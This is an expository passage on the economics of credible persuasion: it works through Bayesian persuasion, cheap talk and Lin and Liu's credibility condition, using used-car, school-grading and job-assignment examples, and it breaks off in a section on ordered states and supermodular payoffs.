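# Credible persuasion when the receiver sees only the distribution of messages

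## What does a sender gain from being bound to a reporting policy?

In the economics of information, credible persuasion concerns an informed sender who reports on many cases to a receiver, who acts on each report. The receiver can check how often each message comes up but not which cases receive it. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2024) asked how far the sender can still sway the receiver with this check in place. Their work builds on Bayesian persuasion, an older theory in which the sender must follow a reporting rule that she announced in advance. We start with the older theory because it shows how much a binding rule is worth to her.

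The sender knows the state, a fact about each case such as the quality of a car, and the receiver does not. The receiver reads the sender's reports. Before reading any report, he has a prior, which is the probability he gives to each state from general knowledge alone. The sender's reporting policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing a message in each state. The message distribution is the share of all reports that carry each message.

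### The used-car seller

A small example carries most of the theory. It comes from the working paper that preceded the published article, Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2022). Everyone knows that 30% of the cars on a lot are good and 70% are bad, but only the seller knows which are which. All cars sell at the same fixed price, so the buyer decides only whether to buy. The payoffs are these:

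| | Seller, if she sells | Seller, if she keeps the car | Buyer, if he buys | Buyer, if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad car | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The seller gets 2 from any sale. An unsold good car is worth 1 to her and an unsold bad car is worth nothing, so she always prefers to sell. If the buyer thinks the car is good with probability *p*, his average gain from buying is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so he buys when *p* is at least one half. At exactly one half he is indifferent and is assumed to buy. This assumption matters little, because the seller could make him strictly prefer buying by being very slightly more selective.

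If the seller reports nothing, the buyer relies on his prior of 0.3 and refuses every car, so the seller's average payoff per car is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. If she reveals the quality of every car, he buys the good ones and her average payoff rises to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

She can do better than either by blurring her reports to the right degree. Let her use two messages, pass and fail. She passes every good car and also a fraction *q* of the bad ones. A buyer who knows this policy and sees a pass can work out the chance of a good car with Bayes' rule, which divides the probability that a car is good and passes by the probability that it passes:

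P(good | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

Revising a prior after seeing a message is called Bayesian updating, and the revised probability is the posterior. The posterior stays at or above one half as long as 0.7*q* is at most 0.3, so *q* can be as high as 3/7. At that value, the seller passes all the good cars (30% of the lot) and an equal number of bad ones. The buyer buys every car that passes and knows that the remaining 40%, which fail, are bad. The seller's payoff is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per car, four times the payoff from staying silent.

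No policy gives the seller more than 1.2. Suppose she passes a share *g* of the good cars and a share *b* of the bad ones. If passed cars sell, her payoff is 0.3(1 + *g*) + 1.4*b*. The buyer buys passed cars only if at least as many of them are good as bad, so *b* can be at most 3*g*/7. Her payoff is then at most 0.3 + 0.9*g*, which reaches its maximum of 1.2 when she passes every good car. Each good car she passes earns her 1 more than keeping it would, and lets her pass one bad car for a gain of 2. Extra messages would not help her, because she could merge any two messages that get the same response from the buyer without changing that response.

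*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) used the same arithmetic earlier, in an example where a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its full result to a judge. Three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the seller cares which cars she is left with. Despite this difference, the best policy is the same for both senders as long as they must keep to their policies.

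Neither receiver is deceived. By Bayes' rule, the posteriors must average to the prior, and on the car lot 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The seller therefore cannot make the buyer more optimistic on average. She profits because his decision is all or nothing. He would refuse every car at a belief of 0.3 anyway, so bad news about the failed cars loses her no sales, and it lets her raise his belief about the others just enough for him to buy them.

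Kamenica and Gentzkow show this geometrically by plotting the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief *p*. The car seller's payoff equals *p* below one half, where she keeps every car, and then jumps to 2. A policy that splits the prior into two posteriors gives her a payoff on the straight segment joining the corresponding points of the graph. The best she can do at each prior is therefore the height of the graph's concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. Here the envelope rises as 4*p* until it reaches 2 at one half and is flat from there on, so her best expected payoff at a prior of 0.3 is 1.2. According to Kamenica (2019), *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler devised the method in the 1960s for a study of arms-control negotiations.

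### Outcomes and obedience

Messages matter only through what they lead the receiver to do, so it often helps to drop them and record which cars he ends up buying. The outcome distribution is the joint distribution of states and receiver actions that a policy and the receiver's responses produce. Under the seller's best policy it looks like this:

| | Buy | Not buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 0% | 30% |
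| Bad | 30% | 40% | 70% |

The totals on the right have to match the prior, since no reporting policy alters the cars. They are not the only restriction, because the buyer chooses for himself. Obedience is the condition that each action he takes is his best one, given what the message tells him. Write π(θ, *a*) for the share of cases in which the state is θ and the receiver takes action *a*, and *u*(θ, *a*) for his payoff. For every action *a* in use and every alternative *a*′, obedience requires

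Σ π(θ, *a*) *u*(θ, *a*) ≥ Σ π(θ, *a*) *u*(θ, *a*′),

where both sums run over the states. In the first column of the table, buying yields 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, exactly what he would get by refusing those cars. In the second, refusing yields 0 and buying would yield −0.4. Both columns pass.

The word "obedience" comes from treating messages as recommendations. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, explain that this loses no generality because every message leads to some action, so we can label the message with that action and ask whether the receiver would follow the advice. Their earlier paper, *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2016), gives the example of a bank regulator advising a depositor. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who stays loses 1 if the bank is insolvent and gains somewhat less than 1, say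 0.9, if it is solvent. A depositor who runs gets 0. Without advice, he runs. He will obey a regulator who advises him to stay whenever the bank is solvent and nine times in ten when it is insolvent. If the regulator always advised him to stay, the advice would carry no information and he would run.

Obedience involves the receiver's payoffs and never the sender's. One can therefore find every outcome that some reporting policy could bring about, and only afterwards ask which of them the sender likes best. For the car lot, the outcomes in which the buyer obeys form a triangle in the shares *g* and *b*, and every one of them is a mixture of its three corners:

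| Corner | Cars sold | Seller's payoff per car | Buyer's payoff per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Full revelation | 30% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Seller's best policy | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |

The seller gets the whole gain from her best policy. The policy does inform the buyer, since it identifies 40% of the cars as certainly bad, but the last column shows that he is no better off than if he had never visited the lot.

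### What happens without the commitment

These results assume full commitment, meaning that the sender must follow the reporting policy she announced. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender picks a policy and the receiver observes it before the state and the message are randomly drawn. The sender cannot distort or suppress a message she dislikes.

Without a binding policy, the seller can look at each car and say whatever she likes about it at no cost, which economists call cheap talk. If the buyer bought the cars that passed, she would pass every car, because a sale at 2 beats keeping a car worth 1 or 0. A pass would then carry no information, so the buyer's belief would stay at 0.3 and he would stop buying. Different or additional messages would not help, because she would always send whichever one sold best. She ends up with 0.3 per car. Being able to commit to a reporting policy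 is therefore worth 0.9 per car to her, three quarters of what she earns with commitment.

Cheap talk can sometimes convey information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender whose private information is a single number. In equilibrium, she divides the range of possible values into parts and, in effect, reports only which part contains the true value. Under some further assumptions, and if the two parties settle on the equilibrium with the most parts, the receiver does better the closer their preferences are. The car seller, by contrast, wants the same response to every car, so she has no reason to distinguish one car from another in her reports.

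In intermediate cases, a sender may be allowed to withhold facts but not to lie, or may find lying costly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender in any such game can't gain more than she would under full commitment. The car seller therefore can't get more than 1.2 however she communicates, and the open question is how close to 1.2 she can get when she is only partly bound.

Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that full commitment is a strong assumption and defend it with examples. United States law obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. They also list a school that chooses a coarse grading policy and an agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals. These last two look weaker to me than the others in one respect that matters here, though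 the

 school and the agency can certainly announce a policy. An outsider can compare a finished trial with its registered design, but has no such record against which to compare a grade. Lin and Liu press this objection: a sender may claim to have adopted a policy, and often nobody can monitor whether she keeps to it.

### Many cases under one policy

Outsiders can often see the overall tally of messages, which makes sense only if the model is read as describing many cases at once. Kamenica explains this reading through school grades. A school has many students, and everyone knows how ability is distributed among them. The grading policy turns each level of ability into a grade, perhaps with some randomness because attendance or another trait unrelated to ability also counts. Employers are the receiver, and the school wants the policy with the best average placement. The school may even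 know every student's ability before it chooses the policy. With a large enough population this makes no difference, because the mix of abilities is already known.

On a lot of 1,000 cars, the probabilities become counts, with 300 good cars and 700 bad ones. The seller's best policy passes 600 cars, half of them good, and fails the other 400. Lin and Liu assume a continuum of cases, an idealized infinite population, so a policy fixes the share of each message exactly, with no chance variation from sampling.

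The share of reports that carry each message is sometimes public. Lin and Liu point out that many universities publish their grade distributions, and that the distribution of credit rating agencies' scores is also public. Both kinds of sender have a motive to inflate their reports: a school wants its graduates to find good jobs, and an agency may hope that a generous rating will bring future business. A public distribution limits this somewhat, because a university that has announced its shares of A's, B's and C's cannot give every student an A without anyone noticing.

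Lin and Liu place their sender between full commitment and cheap talk. She must deliver the message distribution she promised, but nobody sees the rule she uses to label individual cases. On the car lot, a buyer who counts 600 passes and 400 fails has found exactly what the seller announced, but he would find the same count if only 100 of the 600 passed cars were good, or if none were. From the count alone, he can conclude only that the chance a passed car is good lies between zero and one half, and he is willing to buy only if it is one half. The seller would rather keep good cars than bad ones.

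## When is a reporting policy credible?

Suppose the seller announces her best policy for the lot of 1,000 cars, which is to pass all 300 good cars and 300 of the bad ones. The buyer believes her and buys every car that passes. She then fails the 300 good cars and passes 300 more bad ones instead. The buyer still counts 600 passes and 400 fails, so the seller still sells 600 cars at 2 each. But the unsold cars now include the 300 good ones, each worth 1 to her. Per car on the lot, her payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the buyer, who had been breaking even, loses 0.6.

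This switch is an undetectable deviation, meaning a change to another policy with the same message distribution. Lin and Liu call a reporting policy credible if, given how the receiver responds to each message, no undetectable deviation benefits the sender. By this definition, the seller's best policy is not credible, even if we assume she must issue 600 passes.

### Credible policies and stable outcomes

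Let λ(θ, *m*) be the share of all cases that are in state θ and receive message *m*. In the car lot example, a policy λ is a table with a row for each quality and a column for each message. The row totals are the shares of good and bad cars, which the seller cannot change, and the column totals are the message distribution she has promised. Let D(λ) be the set of all policies with the same row and column totals as λ. Every undetectable deviation from λ leads to another policy in D(λ).

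Let σ(*m*) be the action the receiver takes after message *m*, and *v*(θ, *a*) the sender's payoff when the state is θ and he takes action *a*. The policy λ is credible, given the responses σ, if for every policy λ′ in D(λ)

Σ λ(θ, *m*) *v*(θ, σ(*m*)) ≥ Σ λ′(θ, *m*) *v*(θ, σ(*m*)),

where both sums run over all states and messages.

The receiver's responses σ are the same on both sides of the inequality because an undetectable deviation changes neither the messages he sees nor how often he sees them. Under full commitment he would react, because he observes the policy itself. If the seller announced that she would pass 600 bad cars and fail everything else, the buyer would refuse the cars that passed and buy the ones that failed, since three quarters of those are good. She would earn 0.8 per car, which is less than 1.2. Switching secretly is profitable only because the buyer keeps buying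 the cars that pass.

The receiver is not naive, though. He cannot see a deviation, but he knows the sender's payoffs and can work out which deviations would tempt her. Lin and Liu therefore add a condition that they call receiver incentive compatibility: his response to each message must be his best one, given the policy the sender actually follows. With *u* for his payoff as before, this means that for every message *m* in use and every action *a*

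Σ λ(θ, *m*) *u*(θ, σ(*m*)) ≥ Σ λ(θ, *m*) *u*(θ, *a*),

where the sums now run over the states only. Adding up these inequalities over all the messages that lead to the same action gives the obedience condition.

An outcome distribution is stable if it arises from a policy and responses that meet both conditions. The share π(θ, *a*) is the sum of λ(θ, *m*) over the messages to which the receiver responds with *a*. Lin and Liu compare the idea to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither party gains by changing strategy alone, but here the sender can change strategy only within D(λ).

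Either condition can hold without the other. When the seller follows her best policy and the buyer buys every car that passes, he is responding optimally, but her policy is not credible. After the switch, she has no good cars left to hold back, so the new policy is credible given his responses. But he is now paying for 600 bad cars and would do better to stop buying.

The no-information outcome is always stable, so at least one stable outcome always exists. Suppose the sender's messages carry no information, and the receiver responds to all of them with the action that is best given the prior. His response is optimal because he has learned nothing from the messages. The sender cannot gain by rearranging her messages, because he takes the same action whatever she sends, so her policy is credible.

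The same argument applies to some informative policies. If half the cars get a message that leaves the buyer with a belief of 0.2 and half get one that leaves him with 0.4, he refuses them all, so the seller gains nothing by swapping messages between cars. The policy is therefore credible, but the information it provides doesn't change the buyer's decision about any car.

### Why the seller cannot sell a single car

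A policy of honest reporting, in which the seller passes only the 300 good cars, is not credible either. If she passed 300 bad cars instead, she would still sell 300 cars but keep all the good ones, raising her payoff from 0.6 to 0.9 per car.

Lin and Liu prove that no other policy does better. Suppose that in some stable outcome the buyer buys after a message *m*₁. He must then believe that a car with this message is good with probability at least one half. Because his posteriors average to the prior of 0.3, some other message *m*₂ must leave him with a belief below 0.3, and he refuses the cars that carry it. So some cars with *m*₁ are good and some cars with *m*₂ are bad. Suppose the seller swaps the messages of one such good car and one such bad car. She still sells one of the two cars for 2, but she now keeps the good one, worth 1 to her, instead of the bad one, worth 0. She gains 1,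 and the message frequencies don't change. The policy was therefore not credible, which contradicts the assumption that the outcome was stable.

The proof does not depend on the number of messages or how often each is sent, so the seller cannot change the result by choosing different frequencies. In every stable outcome the buyer refuses every car and the seller earns 0.3 per car, the same as under cheap talk, so publishing the pass rate on this lot helps neither of them. This is bad for the buyer too, because honest reports would be worth 0.3 per car to him.

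### A school with the same frequencies

Lin and Liu compare the car lot example with one in which a school reports on its students to an employer. Three in ten students are strong and the rest are weak. The employer's payoffs match the car buyer's, so he hires a student who is at least as likely to be strong as weak. The school gets 2 if he hires a strong student, 1 if he hires a weak one, and 0 if he turns a student down.

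Such a school may well fix its grade frequencies. Kamenica and Lin (2024) call this a mandated curve in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. Their example is the University of Chicago Law School, which sets in advance the share of students who will receive grades in a given narrow range.

By the same arithmetic, a school with full commitment would choose the seller's policy. It would pass all the strong students and 3/7 of the weak ones, for a payoff of 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9.

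This policy is credible. In a school of 1,000 students, 600 pass and 300 of these are strong. All the strong students already pass, so the school can change who passes without changing the frequencies only by failing some strong students and passing equally many weak ones. Each such swap replaces a placement worth 2 with one worth 1.

The following table compares the two senders when each passes 600 of 1,000 cases and the receiver keeps accepting everything that passes. The payoffs are averages over all 1,000 cases.

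| Good cars or strong students among the 600 passes | Seller's payoff | School's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The buyer and the employer see the same frequencies and have the same payoffs in the table. But only the employer can rely on a pass, because the two know different things about the sender's payoffs. A receiver who saw the frequencies but did not know the sender's payoffs could not tell which of the two situations he was in.

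Lin and Liu trace the difference to how the two parties' incentives change with quality. The buyer is more eager to buy a better car but the seller is less eager to sell it, whereas a stronger student makes the employer more eager to hire and the school more eager to place him.

### A test for two actions

When the receiver has only two actions, we can turn this idea into an exact test. Call the actions high and low, for example buying and not buying, and let *G*(θ) be what the sender gains in state θ if he takes the high action instead of the low one:

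*G*(θ) = *v*(θ, high) − *v*(θ, low).

With μ(θ) for the prior share of state θ, the sender's average payoff is

Σ μ(θ) *v*(θ, low) + Σ π(θ, high) *G*(θ).

The sender cannot change the first sum. The message frequencies and the receiver's response to each message are fixed, so how often he takes the high action is fixed too. She can choose only which cases get the high action, and she does best by choosing those where her gain from it is largest.

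We rank the states by *G*. The policy is credible exactly when every state where some cases get the high action ranks at least as high as every state where some cases get the low action.

To see why a credible policy must pass this test, suppose that some cases in state θ get the high action and some in state θ′ get the low one, even though *G*(θ′) is larger than *G*(θ). The sender can take a share ε of all cases from each group and swap their messages. She gains ε(*G*(θ′) − *G*(θ)) without changing the message frequencies.

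Conversely, suppose no such pair of states exists. Then there is a cutoff *c* such that *G* is at least *c* in every state where the high action occurs and at most *c* in every state where the low action occurs. A deviation keeps the number of high actions the same, so it can only take the high action from some cases and give it to equally many cases that had the low action. *G* is at least *c* in the cases that lose the high action and at most *c* in the cases that receive it, so the sender cannot gain.

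On the car lot, the seller receives 2 for any car she sells, and an unsold car is worth 1 to her if it is good and 0 if it is bad. She therefore gains 2 − 1 = 1 from selling a good car and 2 − 0 = 2 from selling a bad one. Because she gains more from selling bad cars, in a credible policy she sells good cars only after she has sold every bad one. At most 30% of the cars sold would then be good, which is too few for the buyer, so we again conclude that he buys nothing.

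The school gains 2 from passing a strong student and 1 from passing a weak one. Its policy is credible when it doesn't fail any strong student while passing a weak one. This leaves many stable outcomes. The school can pass any share of strong students and no weak ones, or all strong students and any share of weak ones up to 3/7. Its payoff in these outcomes ranges from 0 to 0.9.

The test also rules out some policies that do the employer no harm, and sometimes the employer would gain if the school abandoned them. Suppose the school passes 150 of its 300 strong students and 100 of its 700 weak ones. The employer is willing to hire all 250, since most of them are strong. The policy is still not credible, because the school would rather replace the 100 weak students with 100 more strong ones. That swap would raise the school's payoff from 0.4 to 0.5 and the employer's from 0.05 to 0.25.

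With three or more actions, a policy may not be credible even if the sender can't gain by swapping the actions between any two cases, because the sender may still gain by rotating the actions among several cases at once. Lin and Liu's general theorem covers these rotations too.

### Between cheap talk and full commitment

Every cheap-talk equilibrium in which the receiver does not randomise is also credible. In each state of such an equilibrium, the sender cannot gain by sending a different message, so she cannot gain from any change of policy, including one that keeps the message frequencies the same. The receiver's condition is the same in both settings, so it also holds.

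The school example shows that the reverse does not hold. If the school could give any grade, it would pass every student, and the employer would stop hiring, just as the buyer stops buying. The school's payoff is 0 under cheap talk and 0.9 when it has to keep its grade frequencies fixed.

We can read the cutoff *c* from the two-action test as what the sender gives up to induce one more high action. Since the number of passes is fixed, the school can pass another student only by failing someone else. Under its best policy it gives up a weak student's placement, which is worth 1 to it, so *c* is 1. The school then gains from passing a strong student and is indifferent about passing a weak one, so it is willing to pass some weak students and fail others. In cheap talk the school gives up nothing by passing another student, so *c* would have to be 0. Its gain is above 0 for every student, so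 it would want to pass them all. No cutoff works for the seller, because selling good cars while keeping bad ones would require *c* to be both at most 1 and at least 2.

The proviso about randomising reflects Lin and Liu's assumption that the receiver takes only one action after each message. They make this assumption to set aside cases in which he randomises to deter the sender from deviating, though they remark in an earlier draft that their analysis extends to such cases. Kamenica and Lin allow the receiver to randomise in their version of the definition, which they call a curve equilibrium.

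An example in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows how randomising can help. A think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Only one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Regardless of which one is good, the think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if he adopts reform 1 and 0 if he adopts neither. The lawmaker gets 4 from the good reform, 0 from the bad one and 3 from adopting neither, so he adopts a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good.

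If the lawmaker always followed the advice, the think tank would always recommend reform 2, and he would learn nothing. Suppose instead that each recommendation is right exactly 75% of the time. When the think tank recommends reform 1, he adopts it. When it recommends reform 2, he is indifferent between reform 2 and no reform, so he loses nothing by tossing a coin to decide. Either recommendation is then worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to lie.

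He does not need the coin if he can check how often the think tank recommends each reform. If it must recommend each one half the time, it can name the good reform every time and he can always follow its advice. Switching recommendations between cases would not change how often he adopts each reform, so the think tank would gain nothing by it. Its average payoff is 1.5.

For any sender, as Jain notes, the best payoff under fixed message frequencies lies somewhere from her best cheap-talk payoff up to her full-commitment payoff. Our two senders sit at opposite ends of that range:

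| | Cheap talk | Best stable outcome | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seller | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| School | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Kamenica and Lin show that, barring coincidences among the payoffs, cheap talk gives the sender her full-commitment payoff exactly when one of her best full-commitment policies involves no randomness. When the two payoffs are equal, letting the receiver check message frequencies can't raise the sender's payoff. If the receiver has two actions, there are many states, and we draw all the payoffs at random from the same range, the two are equal about a quarter of the time.

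Our school's best policy passes some weak students and fails others just like them. Kamenica and Lin call grading unfair when students who are alike in every respect that matters to the school or the employer get different grades. They prove that, barring coincidences in the employer's payoffs, if a school gains more from a better placement the stronger the student is, and if fixing a curve gives it a higher payoff than free grading, then all of its best policies under a curve are unfair. Our school shows why. If it starts by passing exactly its strong students, the employer strictly prefers to hire everyone who passes. The school can therefore announce a curve with a few more passes and give them to weak students, and he will still hire everyone who passes. It keeps adding passes until he is indifferent, and by then it has passed 300 weak students and failed 400. Fair grading would give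 the school a payoff of 0.6.

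## How can credibility be checked with many states and actions?

When the receiver has three or more actions, the sender may gain from a rotation of messages even though no swap of two messages would help. The following example, invented for this report rather than taken from Lin and Liu, shows how.

A training college reports on its graduates to an employer who is hiring for three kinds of job. A third of the graduates are of type 1, a third of type 2 and a third of type 3. The employer gets 1 when a graduate's job has the same number as her type, and 0 otherwise. The college's payoffs are these:

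| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Type 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the college reports every type truthfully and the employer gives every graduate the matching job. The college then gets 1 per graduate. If it swaps the reports of a type 1 and a type 2 graduate, the type 1 graduate gets job 2, which gives the college 1.5, and the type 2 graduate gets job 1, which gives it 0. The college's total for the two falls from 2 to 1.5. Swapping types 2 and 3, or types 1 and 3, lowers the total by the same amount.

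But the college can also take one graduate of each type and move each to the next job, with the type 3 graduate going to job 1. The college's total payoff from the three rises from 3 to 4.5, and it still sends each report equally often. If it does this with all graduates, its payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 per graduate and the employer's falls from 1 to 0. Truthful reporting is therefore not credible, even though no swap of two reports is profitable.

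### The theorem

A general test has to cover rotations of any length. Call a state-action pair in use if some cases in that state get that action, so that π(θ, *a*) is above zero. Take any list of pairs in use, (θ₁, *a*₁), …, (θₙ, *a*ₙ), and let each state take over the action of the next pair on the list, with the last state taking *a*₁. An outcome distribution is cyclically monotone for the sender if no such rotation raises her total payoff. In symbols, with *a*ₙ₊₁ standing for *a*₁,

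Σ *v*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *v*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁),

where both sums run from *i* = 1 to *n*. Theorem 1 of the 2022 working paper by Lin and Liu states that an outcome distribution is stable if and only if it is obedient for the receiver and cyclically monotone for the sender.

For a list of two pairs, the inequality means that the sender can't gain by swapping the two actions. If one action is high and the other low, the inequality rearranges to the two-action test, *G*(θ) ≥ *G*(θ′), where θ is the state with the high action and θ′ the state with the low one.

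The theorem's conditions do not involve messages. If an outcome fails either condition, the sender cannot achieve it by adding messages or changing how often she uses them. If it meets both, one message per action is enough. Cyclical monotonicity depends only on which state-action pairs occur, not on how common they are, so truthful reporting by the college would fail it for any mix of the three types, as long as all three occur. The shares do matter for obedience, because they determine what the receiver believes after each message.

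### Why it is enough to check cycles

It is easy to see that a stable outcome must be cyclically monotone. Suppose some rotation is profitable. For each pair on the list, the sender has a message that she sends in state θᵢ and that the receiver answers with *a*ᵢ. She takes a small share ε of all cases from each pair and gives them the message belonging to the next pair. Each message loses ε cases and gains ε cases, so its frequency doesn't change. Her payoff changes by

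ε [ Σ *v*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁) − Σ *v*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ) ],

which is positive. She has found a profitable undetectable deviation, so the policy was not credible. Obedience follows from the receiver's best responses, as before.

Now suppose that an outcome is obedient and no rotation is profitable. Let the sender recommend each action with its own message. Because the outcome is obedient, the receiver is willing to follow every recommendation. We still have to rule out gains from complicated deviations that relabel many cases at once.

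Suppose there are finitely many cases, each with its message on a slip of paper. An undetectable deviation redistributes the same slips among the cases. If case A ends up with a different slip, that slip came from some other case B, B's new slip came from some case C, and so on. Because there are finitely many cases and each slip goes to only one of them, this trail must eventually lead back to A. The cases on it form a cycle in which each gets the slip of the next. If any other cases changed slips, we can start a new trail from one of them.

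Every deviation therefore splits into separate cycles, and the sender's gain from it is the sum of her gains from the cycles, so a deviation can be profitable only if at least one of its cycles is.

This argument only works if every share is a whole number of cases out of some common total, which rules out irrational shares such as 1/√2. Lin and Liu handle these by approximation. If a deviation from an outcome with irrational shares is profitable, we can replace all the shares with rational ones close enough that the deviation is still profitable, while keeping the same pairs in use and the old and new message frequencies matched. The rational version must contain a profitable cycle. This cycle involves only pairs that were in use in the original outcome, so that outcome was not cyclically monotone.

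A cycle that repeats a state or an action can be split into shorter cycles with the same combined gain, so if it is profitable, at least one of the shorter cycles must be too. We therefore need to check only cycles that repeat no state and no action. Lin and Liu draw an example with ten cases, three states and three actions, in which a cycle moves actions among five of the cases. One action occurs twice in this cycle, so it can be split into a cycle of three cases and a cycle of two. The cycles we need to check are never longer than the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. (Lin and Liu give a looser limit, the larger of the number of states and the number of messages.) When the receiver had only two actions, these cycles could include at most two cases, which is why checking swaps was enough.

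The list of cycles is now finite but can be long. With ten states, each matched to its own action, there are 1,112,073 cycles to check.

### A price for each message

Optimal transport offers a quicker way to show that a policy is credible. It is the mathematics of moving goods from places that supply them to places that need them at the lowest cost or the highest value. Suppose several mines ship ore to several factories. Each mine's output and each factory's intake are fixed, and the value of a shipment depends on where it starts and ends. If states are mines and messages are factories, the sender's choice among undetectable deviations is exactly this problem. A policy is credible when no other shipping plan with the same outputs and intakes has a higher total value.

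Attach a price ψ(*a*) to each message, where *a* is the action that follows it, and subtract this price from the sender's payoff each time she uses the message. Suppose we can choose the prices so that for every pair (θ, *a*) in use and every other message *a*′

*v*(θ, *a*) − ψ(*a*) ≥ *v*(θ, *a*′) − ψ(*a*′).

At these prices, every case already has the message that gives the sender the highest payoff net of its price, so no deviation can raise her total net payoff. An undetectable deviation uses each message as often as before, which keeps the total of the prices the same. It therefore can't raise her total payoff before prices either, so the policy is credible.

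Conversely, if a policy is credible and there are finitely many states and actions, such prices exist. This is part of Kantorovich duality, the theorem on which Lin and Liu base their formal proof of Theorem 1. Under this theorem, three properties are equivalent: the plan is the best one with its totals, it is cyclically monotone, and prices of this kind exist.

No such prices exist for the college. A type 1 graduate is worth 0.5 more to the college in job 2 than in job 1, so the price of job 2 would have to exceed that of job 1 by at least 0.5. Similarly, the price of job 3 would have to exceed that of job 2 by at least 0.5, and the price of job 1 would have to exceed that of job 3 by at least 0.5. Together, these requirements imply that the price of job 1 exceeds itself by at least 1.5, which is impossible.

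Now change one number in the college's table, so that a type 3 graduate in job 1 is worth 0 instead of 1.5. We can build the prices step by step, starting with a price of 0 for job 1. Moving a type 1 graduate from job 1 to job 2 gains the college 0.5, so we set the price of job 2 at 0.5. Moving a type 2 graduate from job 2 to job 3 gains another 0.5, so the price of job 3 is 1. After we subtract these prices, the college's payoffs are these:

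| | Job 1 (price 0) | Job 2 (price 0.5) | Job 3 (price 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Type 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

In every row, the matching job is at least as good for the college as any other, so truthful reporting is now credible. It is only just credible, because the full rotation would also give the college a total of 3.

The same construction works in general. Any one message in use can be given a price of 0. The price of another message is the largest total gain from a chain of moves that leads from the first message to it, where each move takes a case from one message to the next. If no cycle is profitable, adding a cycle to a chain cannot increase the total gain, so a largest gain exists. The prices meet the condition because adding one more move to the best chain for *a* gives a chain for *a*′. The price of *a*′ is therefore at least the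 price of *a* plus the sender's gain from the extra move.

With ten states, each matched to its own action, someone who has the ten prices can confirm that the policy is credible with 90 comparisons instead of checking more than a million cycles. Someone who has found a profitable cycle can prove that the policy is not credible by adding up two short columns of numbers.

With two actions, the cutoff *c* from earlier is the price of the message for the high action minus the price of the message for the low one.

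### When the prices are real

These prices measure what the sender forgoes when she uses up one of a limited number of messages, and no one actually pays them. The economist Jean-Charles Rochet showed in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that the same condition determines when real prices can serve a similar purpose.

In Rochet's problem, a seller wants to assign a particular bundle of goods to each type of buyer but can't tell the types apart. She can only put a price on each bundle and let the buyers choose. The assignment works if, at those prices, no type would rather have another type's bundle. Rochet proved that such prices exist if and only if the assignment is cyclically monotone for the buyers.

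Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, explains that one half of the proof is easy because the prices cancel when you add up the buyers' conditions around any cycle. We used this argument to show that the college has no prices. The other half is much less obvious, and to prove it he extended a theorem about convex functions by the mathematician Tyrrell Rockafellar.

Each of Rochet's buyers picks a bundle for himself and pays for it, whereas one sender labels all the cases, pays nothing, and has a limited number of each label. *Detecting Profitable Deviations* (Rahman, 2011) shows that the two arrangements are closely related. In Rahman's model, an agent reports his type to a principal, who may also see a signal related to it. Without such a signal, a plan for misreporting is undetectable when the agent reports each type as often as it occurs. Rahman proves that, with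 finitely many types, some scheme of payments makes honest reporting optimal exactly when no undetectable plan is profitable.

Payments cannot deter an undetectable plan, because the agent receives the same average payment as he would by reporting honestly. Under a detectable plan, the agent reports some types too often and others too rarely, so the principal can charge enough for the former and pay enough for the latter to make the plan unprofitable. Deterring different plans may require different payments, but by the minimax theorem of game theory, if the principal can deter each plan separately, a single payment scheme can deter them all.

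A fee on each pass therefore works in the same cases as a fixed number of passes. A fee of 1.5 per pass would make the school pass only its strong students, because the school would net 0.5 from passing a strong student and lose 0.5 from passing a weak one. Fixing the number of passes at the number of strong students would have the same effect. Neither method works for the car seller. She gains more from selling a bad car than a good one, so any fee high enough to stop her passing bad cars would also stop her passing good ones.

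### When states and actions have an order

Many problems have a natural order. Cars range from bad to good, and a buyer's offers from low to high. The sender's payoff is supermodular if a higher action gains her more, or at least no less, in a higher state. That is, for every θ above θ′ and every *a* above *a*′,

*v*(θ, *a*) − *v*(θ, *a*′) ≥ *v*(θ′, *a*) − *v*(θ′, *a*′).

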